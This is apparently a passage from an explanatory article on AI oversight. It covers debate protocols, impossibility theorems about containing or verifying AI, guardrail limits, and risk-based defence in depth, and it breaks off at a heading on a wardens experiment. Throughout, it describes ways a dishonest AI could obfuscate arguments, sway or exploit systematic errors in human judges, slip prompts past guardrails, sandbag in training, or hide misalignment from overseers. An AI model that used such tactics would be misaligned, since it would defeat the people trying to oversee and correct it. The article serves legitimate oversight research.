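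Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is much harder. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, so he has to guess. If he guesses wrong, Alice spends the rest of the debate defending true statements. Even if there were only a million places to look and one flaw, Bob would have to choose the right half 20 times in a row, and his chance of doing that is about one in a million.

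Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is known to be hard. They found no such giveaway in their debates about physics problems. Bob truthfully says that an obfuscated argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. The judge must then either reject every long argument or accept the obfuscated ones along with the correct ones.

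They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw were the argument wrong. An argument can meet this condition if it is short enough, or if it would be wrong only if it contained many flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dealt with the problem in 2023 by requiring Alice to write down every step of an argument that a person could check if given enough time. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because no part of the argument is left unwritten, Bob can find the flaw by going through the text.

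Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly-efficient debate, because both the honest debater and the judge can work quickly. They proved that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If an AI drafted a long legal contract, a person would need to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences.

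A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement among human judges. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning. She excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice loses if the share who agree is too far from three-quarters. The number of ratings needed doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it does depend on K, which limits how much the final answer can shift when people's judgments shift slightly. The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows, but it is little help in estimating what a company would have to pay for them. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, one disputed step would take about 20 million ratings.

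The greater difficulty is writing the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a human can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano had noticed a similar problem with human experts, who can be justifiably confident in an answer because of concepts and experience that would take a very long time to explain to a layperson.

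### Asking the opponent for probabilities

A newer protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question for the judge. Alice gets an opening score for agreeing with Bob's first estimate. After that, she gains points only by correctly predicting the direction of his errors.

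Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be it, which gives each subclaim a probability of 90% and the conclusion a probability of zero. Alice can only guess which subclaim is false, so she will probably choose a true one, where Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error is likely to be about one point, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

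But Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. He could make the conclusion of ten true subclaims look false by slightly lowering his estimate for each. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to small errors in their subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable at a given step if the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A more robust argument has a smaller ρ. In the example above, a 10% chance of error in each subclaim made the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 10.

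When the protocol first appeared in 2025, its main theorem contained an error. The definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim conditional on how other subclaims turn out, but it should have used each subclaim's separate probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as co-authors. Proofs about overseers can be wrong, which is a good reason to have a computer check them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had done this in Lean for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which judgments vary.

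According to the corrected theorem, an honest Alice who knows a stable argument with d levels can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A strategy that often gives wrong answers scores lower on average against a suitable Bob, so training for a high score favours right answers. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish such arguments from false ones.

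Bob's computation stays manageable only if each claim has few subclaims. In the theorem, every additional subclaim multiplies the bound on his work by about eight, so ten subclaims multiply it by around a billion.

The guarantee is also weaker than soundness. It concerns Alice's average score over a range of questions, but a hostile AI might choose an unusual question on which Bob does badly. Bengio's Predictor has the same gap. Bob's strategy also has to suit the particular Alice he faces. The proof constructs that strategy with a procedure nobody can run, because each step requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

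### Random checks on robust arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimates with a simpler rule. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject, at least 50, are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do, or two-thirds.

If her claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, so his chance of picking a false one is at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4. Rounding down to 1/4 gives ρ = 4.

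For arguments with other structures, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, chosen so that any set of lies that could overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The value ρ is the smallest combined weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. In the 66-paper example, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, so any 17 of them weigh 1, and all 66 weigh 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. Complexity theorists call ρ fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the stability measure in the prover-estimator protocol.

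Whether a paper is correct may be too hard to judge directly, so Alice must split that claim into 99 smaller ones, and split each of those in the same way. Three levels of splitting give 99³ = 970,299 end points that a person could judge. If Alice's original claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance at each level of following a lie, so a single run catches her with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. The chance that she goes uncaught in n independent runs is at most (63/64)^n, which falls below 1% at 293 runs. The judge answers one question per run, and therefore 293 questions instead of 970,299.

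The saving disappears if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her. One false paper among the 50 would be enough to overturn her majority, but Bob has only a 1/50 chance of picking it.

| Alice's argument at each of three levels | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims are true, and 50 are needed | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
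| 50 of 99 are true, and 50 are needed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

The rules spare Bob from searching through an argument like that by having him calculate ρ before he picks a subclaim. If ρ is above the agreed limit, Alice loses immediately, even if 50 papers really do support her, so an honest Alice has to find a more robust argument. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on every piece of evidence when each piece requires a fuzzy human judgment.

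The rule excludes the claim that matters most to the invoice company, that none of the eighty files sends customer data to an outside server. A single file that does so makes the claim false, so ρ is 80, and debate saves no work over checking every file. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require a Lean proof for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the fuzzier ones. Debate may be better suited to deciding whether the late-fee rule is fair, if several independent considerations support the same answer.

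Bob's job is now much easier than in the original game because he doesn't have to know which papers are false, so Alice gains nothing by obfuscating. The protection now comes from random checks on a robust argument, so Bob doesn't have to be brilliant or want to win. In the majority example, a simple program could calculate ρ and make the random choice, and the company wouldn't have to worry that Bob might secretly side with Alice.

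Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it works whatever the other does. If the claim is true and Alice can find and answer a sufficiently robust set of subclaims, she wins every run against any Bob. If the claim is false, Bob's random checks catch her with at least the stated probability however she plays, so he doesn't need to study her strategy first, as he would in the prover-estimator protocol. The guarantee covers every individual question, so a hostile AI can't escape it by picking an unusual one.

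Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can use far fewer questions if it learns about human judgment only by asking them. Imagine two worlds in which people would answer almost every final question identically, but the few differences reverse the right verdict on Alice's claim. To tell the worlds apart, a checker has to ask a question on which they differ, and if it asks too few, the differences could all be in questions it is unlikely to ask. If ρ is 4 at each of three levels and the end questions are all different, a checker that is right 99% of the time in both worlds needs at least 63 questions. The protocol's 293 questions are therefore less than five times the minimum. To need fewer than the minimum, a designer would have to know something about how human judgment works inside, much as the sumcheck protocol uses a formula for the problem. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone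 could adapt such methods to people.

### If a debater can sway the judge

All these theorems treat the judge's final answer as correct. In Li and colleagues' proof, a lie reaches the last question with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and Alice then loses because her answer disagrees with the oracle's, which counts as the truth. If Alice can talk the person acting as the oracle into a false answer, the theorem still holds, but its guarantee now applies to the false answer. Treating the judge as an oracle also assumes a form of invariance, in which the judge's answer depends only on the question and not on anything else Alice has said.

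Debate leaves Alice less room for persuasion. The judge in the original game reads everything both sides say, but in Li and colleagues' protocol the judge can answer one narrow question without reading the rest of the case. Irving and colleagues discussed the danger of a strong AI talking a person into something harmful, citing Yudkowsky's games. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough, and that Bob could win by pointing out the attempt. They were less sure about a judge who already believes the false statement Alice opens with, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion.

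Persuasion that works equally well on every question doesn't defeat the protocol, but it does mean the debate has to be run more times. Suppose that whenever a false claim reaches the judge, Alice has a 50% chance of getting it accepted, whatever the question. Each run of the 66-paper debate then catches her with probability at least 1/128, so 588 runs are enough to catch her with 99% probability. If she succeeds 90% of the time, just under 3,000 runs are enough.

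Persuasion that always works on certain questions is much more dangerous, because Alice chooses the subclaims. Suppose that only 49 of the 99 papers support her, but the judge reliably accepts 17 others that don't. Alice can claim all 66, pass the robustness test and never be caught. With three levels, she needs the judge to be wrong about 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 of the 970,299 possible final questions. A judge who is right about 99.5% of them could therefore approve a false conclusion every time.

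The robustness test still helps against stray mistakes. If the rules allowed Alice to rely on 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong judgment among the 970,299 could be enough. With the test, thousands of mistakes have to fall in particular places. That is very unlikely if the mistakes are independent, but they may share a cause. For example, all 17 papers might use the same faulty dataset, which the judge trusts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate may not work partly because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. They also argue that human judgment is systematically flawed on many of the tasks where people would most want AI's help.

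An honest Alice can lose if the judge wrongly rejects a true claim. If this happens at random to 1% of true final claims, her chance of surviving all 293 runs is 0.99^293, or about 5%. The company could instead compare Alice's loss rate with that of an honest debater. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, a dishonest Alice loses about 2.5% of runs and an honest one loses 1%. Telling them apart with 99% reliability would take roughly 1,500 runs. But extra runs won't help if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern that Alice can exploit.

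*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes designing debate to tolerate the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. The protocol could let one debater, Bob, overrule the judge on up to that fraction of questions, choosing those where it helps him most. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

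Deciding which questions to count is difficult. People might be right about 99.5% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange ones that mostly fall in the other 0.5%. Developers can see which questions the debaters end up asking, but they still have to assume that people answer them well. A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could measure ε without an answer key. Someone suggested in reply that larger teams of experts could spend more time on some of the questions, and their answers could be treated as more accurate. The same reader objected that all the judgments relevant to one question might make up less than ε of the total, so Bob could overrule every one of them and beat an honest Alice.

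Debaters also have to learn to play well, and theorems about best play don't ensure that they will. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. One requirement is evidence that the debaters haven't avoided high-reward strategies, as an AI might to stop training from reinforcing them. Another is evidence that human judges reliably reward correct answers on the questions they receive. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case yet. They also limit their sketch to research questions that involve no value judgments, in settings where a few mistakes can do little damage. Neither of the invoice company's decisions would qualify, because the fairness of the late-fee rule is a value judgment and one bad code change could expose every customer's bank details.

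## The case that no overseer can be proven immune

Debate's guarantees depend on a judge who answers correctly, and nobody has proved that any person or AI reliably will. Some researchers think such a proof is impossible. They argue informally that people can't protect an overseer against ideas they can't think of. Others have tried to prove that it is impossible, using theorems about the limits of what programs can decide and what formal rules can prove.

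### Strategies nobody can list in advance

In the Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an AI uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Similarly, designers who could list every argument an untrusted AI might try on their overseer would have to be as good as the AI at inventing arguments.

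People may also fail to recognise a strategy when they see it. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how to cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but they couldn't suggest an air conditioner. Even if they saw the blueprint, they wouldn't expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature. Similarly, reviewers might read every word of an untrusted AI's message and see nothing wrong, because they don't know the fact about the overseer that makes the message effective.

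Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought this pessimism to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Vermeer and Heitzenrater oppose this view in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, summarising it as the belief that an AI far beyond human intellect would be all but omnipotent and that people have no tools to stop it reliably. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is similarly pessimistic, and his *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites a general consensus among researchers that nobody can keep a powerful AI confined. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that Yudkowsky's games with human gatekeepers helped convince the early AI safety community that constraining a superintelligence was a dead end.

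The informal argument is a good reason not to rely on a list of known attacks, but a proof doesn't need one. Freivalds' check catches any wrong matrix product with at least a known probability, even if the AI that produced it knows mathematics that no human has discovered. Yudkowsky accepts that people can contain a superior intelligence in a narrow enough domain. A perfect tic-tac-toe player, for example, can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. *Strong uncontainability* adds that no agent, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people know the relevant laws very precisely.

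Trust in a proof of immunity should therefore depend largely on how well people understand the overseer. *Strong uncontainability* gives human psychology as a domain where people should expect surprises, because it is complicated and the exploits already found in it were often surprising. That is a good reason to doubt any proof that a human judge is immune. Lean's kernel is at the opposite extreme, since it is a small program that applies fixed rules. A neural network is in between, because its developers know every number in it but usually can't predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar input.

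The argument also applies to anything a proof assumes. Even the tic-tac-toe player can be contained only if it can't turn its circuits into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. A proof about an overseer's software wouldn't rule out that kind of attack.

Yudkowsky thinks people might solve every difficulty of AI alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, but that they are not on course to do so in time. The formal arguments are meant to establish the stronger conclusion that no amount of time would be enough.

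### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Most of the formal arguments start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will stop or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

Suppose a program D could always correctly predict whether a program will stop. A programmer could write a program G that runs D on G's own code, then runs forever if D predicts that G will stop, and stops if D predicts that it won't. D is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

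If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will show that it does, but no amount of waiting will show that a program never stops.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. So no general procedure can tell the invoice company whether two versions of a change do the same thing. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

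### The argument against containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to AI. They imagine a checker that decides whether running any given program on any given input will harm people. To show that no such checker can exist, they describe a program that runs another program, T, and then harms people if T ever stops. The combined program harms people if and only if T stops, so a perfect checker of harm would also solve the halting problem.

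*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. The code is short and easy to read. The conjecture has no counterexamples below 4 × 10^18, so no practical test run would reveal a problem.

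An AI is not obviously a program of this kind, so Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that it has at least one way to harm people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general, and that mathematics limits how far one AI can guarantee that another poses no risk of catastrophe.

Their theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right, but not one that rejects whatever it can't prove safe. Such a checker would reject the Goldbach program, wrongly if the conjecture is true, but it would never approve anything harmful. Like ARIA's gatekeeper, it would be sound but not complete, and it could still approve a lot of useful work.

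Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that can be as small as anyone likes but not zero. They observe that people run billions of programs every day without proof that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle that question.

### Proving something about one chosen program

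The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University soon replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem concerns procedures for judging every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. People can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Yampolskiy also notes in *On Controllability of AI* that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works "only for arbitrary programs".

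CSER also rejects the assumption about superintelligence. A person with pencil and paper could carry out the steps of any program, but people have reasons for choosing what they work on. Similarly, engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER claims only that the theorem doesn't make predicting such an AI impossible, not that prediction would be easy in practice.

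A hostile AI chooses what to submit, so if the invoice company accepts code of any kind, its overseer faces arbitrary programs. By Rice's theorem, no overseer can sort all possible submissions correctly. But the company's designers choose the overseer, and they want a proof about that one program. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular overseer never approves a harmful submission. The Lean checker con-leche is a precedent, since it comes with a soundness proof even though no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is true.

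In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude that developers should build AI systems to be provable from the start, rather than check arbitrary ones afterwards. Developers could start with components proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which would give them an infinite family of systems with that property.

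Melo and colleagues particularly want these systems to be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic in each layer, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, its safety is decidable because someone could in principle test all 2^L inputs, though this would take far too much computation. The guarantee of halting can disappear when an agent runs the network in a loop, because the loop may never end. A counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee.

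Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that makes any halting model safe by construction. A judge function examines each output, and the filter replaces any that fails with a harmless default. But their judge function is by definition always right about which outputs are acceptable, and an overseer's designers have no such function. If the judge is a neural network that an AI can mislead, the same proof shows only that the network approved whatever got out.

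### Adding more overseers

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that systems built to halt don't avoid the problem. One fixed, finite machine can be checked, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every statement true of all finite machines. An AI that rewrites itself might need that broader guarantee, because nobody knows in advance which machine it will become.

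Gumbau Mezquita presents a dilemma for scalable oversight. An overseer weaker than the AI it supervises sees only part of that AI's behaviour, so the AI can misbehave unobserved. An overseer strong enough to see everything must itself be a general AI, which people can't certify either. They could add a third AI to supervise the second, and so on, but the top one would always be unsupervised.

The argument about weak overseers depends on a narrow definition of an overseer. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the overseer observes the AI's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, which leaves infinitely many others where the AI could misbehave. An overseer that reads proofs doesn't have this limit, because a finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. Lean's kernel is much less capable than Claude, but it could still check a proof by Claude about every zero of the Riemann zeta function. An overseer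 that judges each action before it takes effect also doesn't need to predict what the AI would do with inputs it never receives.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modification contains a mistake. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain modifications, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification leaves its safety status unchanged. The paper then concludes that even if people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after the modification. The paper's own example contradicts this conclusion. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification turns any program into one that answers at most a single input. Every modified program is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether the original was safe.

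Other modifications do make the prediction impossible in general. A company can avoid them by forbidding its overseer to rewrite itself and by requiring a new proof with each update. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can certify one fixed system at one moment, which includes an overseer frozen between updates.

### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards agency NIST, takes a different approach based on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. The theorem implies that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), released as a preprint in December 2025 and published in a journal in May 2026, adapts it to guardrails that screen the prompts an AI receives. According to a NIST news release, the paper implies that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI disregard its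 rules. If true, this would be a serious problem for any overseer that reads text, because whatever the untrusted AI writes becomes part of the overseer's prompt.

Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy forbids and blocks. Vassilev first argues that Γ is infinite, because someone can always make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. The theorem concerns the following statement about a forbidden prompt x and a number n:

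T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

The proof shows that when n is large, no reliable checker can verify T for any forbidden prompt.

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify T for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of T for some prompt x, and then outputs x.
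3. This search program is short. The only part that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020 bits.
4. A program much shorter than a million bits has therefore output x, so T is false for x. But the checker had verified T, so it wasn't reliable after all.

The reasoning follows a well-known argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but T is about how far someone can compress a prompt. A million repetitions of the letter "a" compress very well and a million random letters don't, but this doesn't determine whether a guardrail blocks either prompt. Vassilev defines Γ so that the policy blocks every prompt in the proof. The search program also has to pick out the forbidden prompts, so the proof assumes that a program can recognise them.

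A filter that blocks every prompt shows the gap. It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet nothing gets through. The theorem also applies to a more useful filter that accepts only the fifty requests on an approved list. If all fifty are harmless, no hostile prompt can get past this filter, even though nobody can prove T for any of the infinitely many prompts it blocks.

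Vassilev's second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length, and it has an additional problem. The limit leaves only finitely many forbidden prompts, and a short enough program can print each one in full, so T is false for all of them when n is large. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker would verify T, but the theorem is supposed to establish a true statement that no checker can verify.

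The claim that some prompt always evades the guardrails therefore doesn't follow from the theorem, although it may still be true of many real systems. Vassilev also supports it on practical grounds, arguing that human language is too rich and ambiguous for a finite set of rules to anticipate every way to express a harmful request. This is plausible for filters that have to accept ordinary requests in ordinary language, but it doesn't apply to an overseer that accepts only formal proofs.

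Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. Organisations should keep searching for prompts that get past their guardrails, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have.

### Evidence that a program will never do something

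Pérez-Acle gives a more careful impossibility result. In it, a gatekeeper reads a program's code and decides whether to let it run. The gatekeeper has unlimited time but may rely only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle calls each piece of such evidence a receipt.

If the rule is that a program must never open the safe, a violation is easy to prove. The proof only has to give the number of the step at which the program opens the safe, and anyone can run the program that far to check. A thousand harmless steps don't prove compliance, because the program might open the safe on the next one. Some safe programs can be proven safe, but no system of checkable proofs can cover all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem.

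Pérez-Acle compares this rule with two others.

| Rule | Can receipts cover every violation? | Can receipts cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The rule about secrets is harder to check because a program can leak information by publishing nothing. If it publishes a report for one value of the secret and nothing for the other, an observer can't tell whether the second run is slow or will never publish.

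In general, receipts can confirm exactly the facts about visible behaviour that a finite record can settle. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing requirements that a program meets by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

Every sound rulebook also fails to approve some safe program that is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checker. This program searches for a receipt certifying that it is safe, and opens the safe only if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't allow such a receipt, because the program would find it and break the rule. So the program searches forever and does no harm, but the rulebook never approves it. Adding a special rule to approve this program would produce a longer rulebook, which would fail to approve a different safe program.

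Pérez-Acle assumes a rulebook that never approves a forbidden program, and shows that it must also fail to approve some safe ones. This does not show that a hostile AI can get a forbidden program approved.

### Time limits

With a time limit, the overseer can check all three rules. If the invoice company's billing job has to finish within an hour, the overseer can run it for an hour in a sealed copy of the system and see whether it sends out customer data. Each new set of invoices would need another run.

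An overseer can't always save time by reading a program's code instead of running it and still be right. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the overseer on the program's own code, then does the opposite of what the overseer predicted. The program has time to do this if the overseer reaches its verdict well before the time limit. Pérez-Acle built eight simple gatekeepers and tested each against a program of this kind, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the time, were wrong at every limit. A fast overseer can avoid such mistakes only by sometimes declining to answer.

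All real computers have finite memory, so questions about their behaviour are decidable in principle. But a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and in the worst case an always-correct checker needs about that many steps. Even 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the related claim that checking an AI's safety is intractable in the worst case.

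Pérez-Acle also measured how often these difficulties arise by chance, using 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule almost immediately. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs, and a 128-step test missed none.

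For the rule about secrets, between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, kept failing however long the test ran. In the longest tests, each of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

The results are reassuring about accidental violations, because random programs rarely delay a violation for long. But a hostile AI can write a program that does. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps. The invoice company therefore can't use an overseer's error rate on ordinary code to estimate how the overseer would do against code designed to deceive it.

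### A list that is good enough

A gatekeeper can be useful without judging every program correctly. Let P be the set of permitted programs and O the smaller set of programs that the gatekeeper must approve. It needs a checkable set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

This set contains everything the gatekeeper has to approve and nothing forbidden. It doesn't matter which other permitted programs A leaves out.

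Engineers already use gatekeepers of this kind. The eBPF verifier allows an extension to run inside an operating system's kernel only if it can prove that the extension is safe, so it rejects some safe extensions too. The invoice company could require billing changes to use a restricted language that has no command for opening a network connection. The overseer would only have to check that each change follows the language's grammar, and no argument from the untrusted AI could affect the result. The company would still have to trust the software that runs the language, and it would need another way to handle code that has to use the network.

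Simple lists can leave out many safe machines. Pérez-Acle tested some on every possible model of a small machine. A list that accepted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For secrets, a list that accepted only machines that publish nothing covered 35.3% of the safe machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. More elaborate lists could cover more, but a company should mainly care whether the list includes the programs it needs.

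All of this assumes an exact rule. Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation in the model is a specified event and doesn't represent harm in general. The theorems therefore support neither side on a question such as whether the late-fee rule is fair.

### Limits on the attacker

The untrusted AI can't solve the halting problem either. In a report for the think tank RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose safeguards based on limits from computation, information theory and physics that no intelligence could overcome.

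One of their examples is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining each letter with a random letter from a key used only once. An eavesdropper who intercepts seven encrypted letters can find one key that turns them into "approve" and another that turns them into "decline", but can't tell which is right. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the encrypted letters don't contain the answer.

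Encryption doesn't protect an overseer from persuasion, because the overseer has to read what the untrusted AI writes. Vermeer and Heitzenrater discuss how an AI could get around safeguards by persuading people. They hypothesise that persuasion may fail and that attempts risk detection. They suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret among them, so that persuading one person isn't enough. This would help less if the overseers were copies of one AI model, since a message that persuaded one copy would probably persuade the others.

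A stricter limit is to shorten the message. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by Yampolskiy to let an AI answer only yes or no. That is one bit, which allows two possible messages, while 20 bits allow about a million. For any given case, the designers of an AI overseer could try every possible message in advance and see whether any leads it to approve something harmful. They would have to reset the overseer after each trial, which they couldn't do with a person. Each extra bit doubles the number of trials, and a single line of 80 characters already allows far more messages than anyone could test.

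## The case for a fallible overseer whose failures are measured

Many AI developers assume that some attacks will get past an overseer, and don't expect to prove it safe. They measure how often attacks succeed, back the overseer up with other safeguards, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the AI they are running now. They reassess that risk when they build a more capable AI.

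### Acceptable failure rates

ARIA wanted its gatekeepers to give the kind of safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and aviation. But regulators in those industries set limits on failure rates and don't demand proof that accidents are impossible. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for civilian aircraft and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a nuclear reactor.

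Engineers reach such low rates by placing several safeguards in series, which they call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion times.

Dung and Mai also argue that a mathematical guarantee would not remove the need for layered defences. The formal definition of safety might be too narrow, or the provably safe system might perform so poorly that nobody uses it. Every method depends on people who write code and on hardware that can break. They note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and that Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing how to prevent the misuse of AI.

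Anthropic describes the danger from its models as a level of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) put the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that this judgment covered two named models, and future models only within a stated scope. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" by that month.

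Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight main claims, most of which include a rough probability. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all its behaviour. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for most milder kinds of misalignment. It is therefore less confident in its safeguards against an AI that is hostile in everything it does and hides it, which is the kind of AI that most needs an overseer.

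### The wardens experiment

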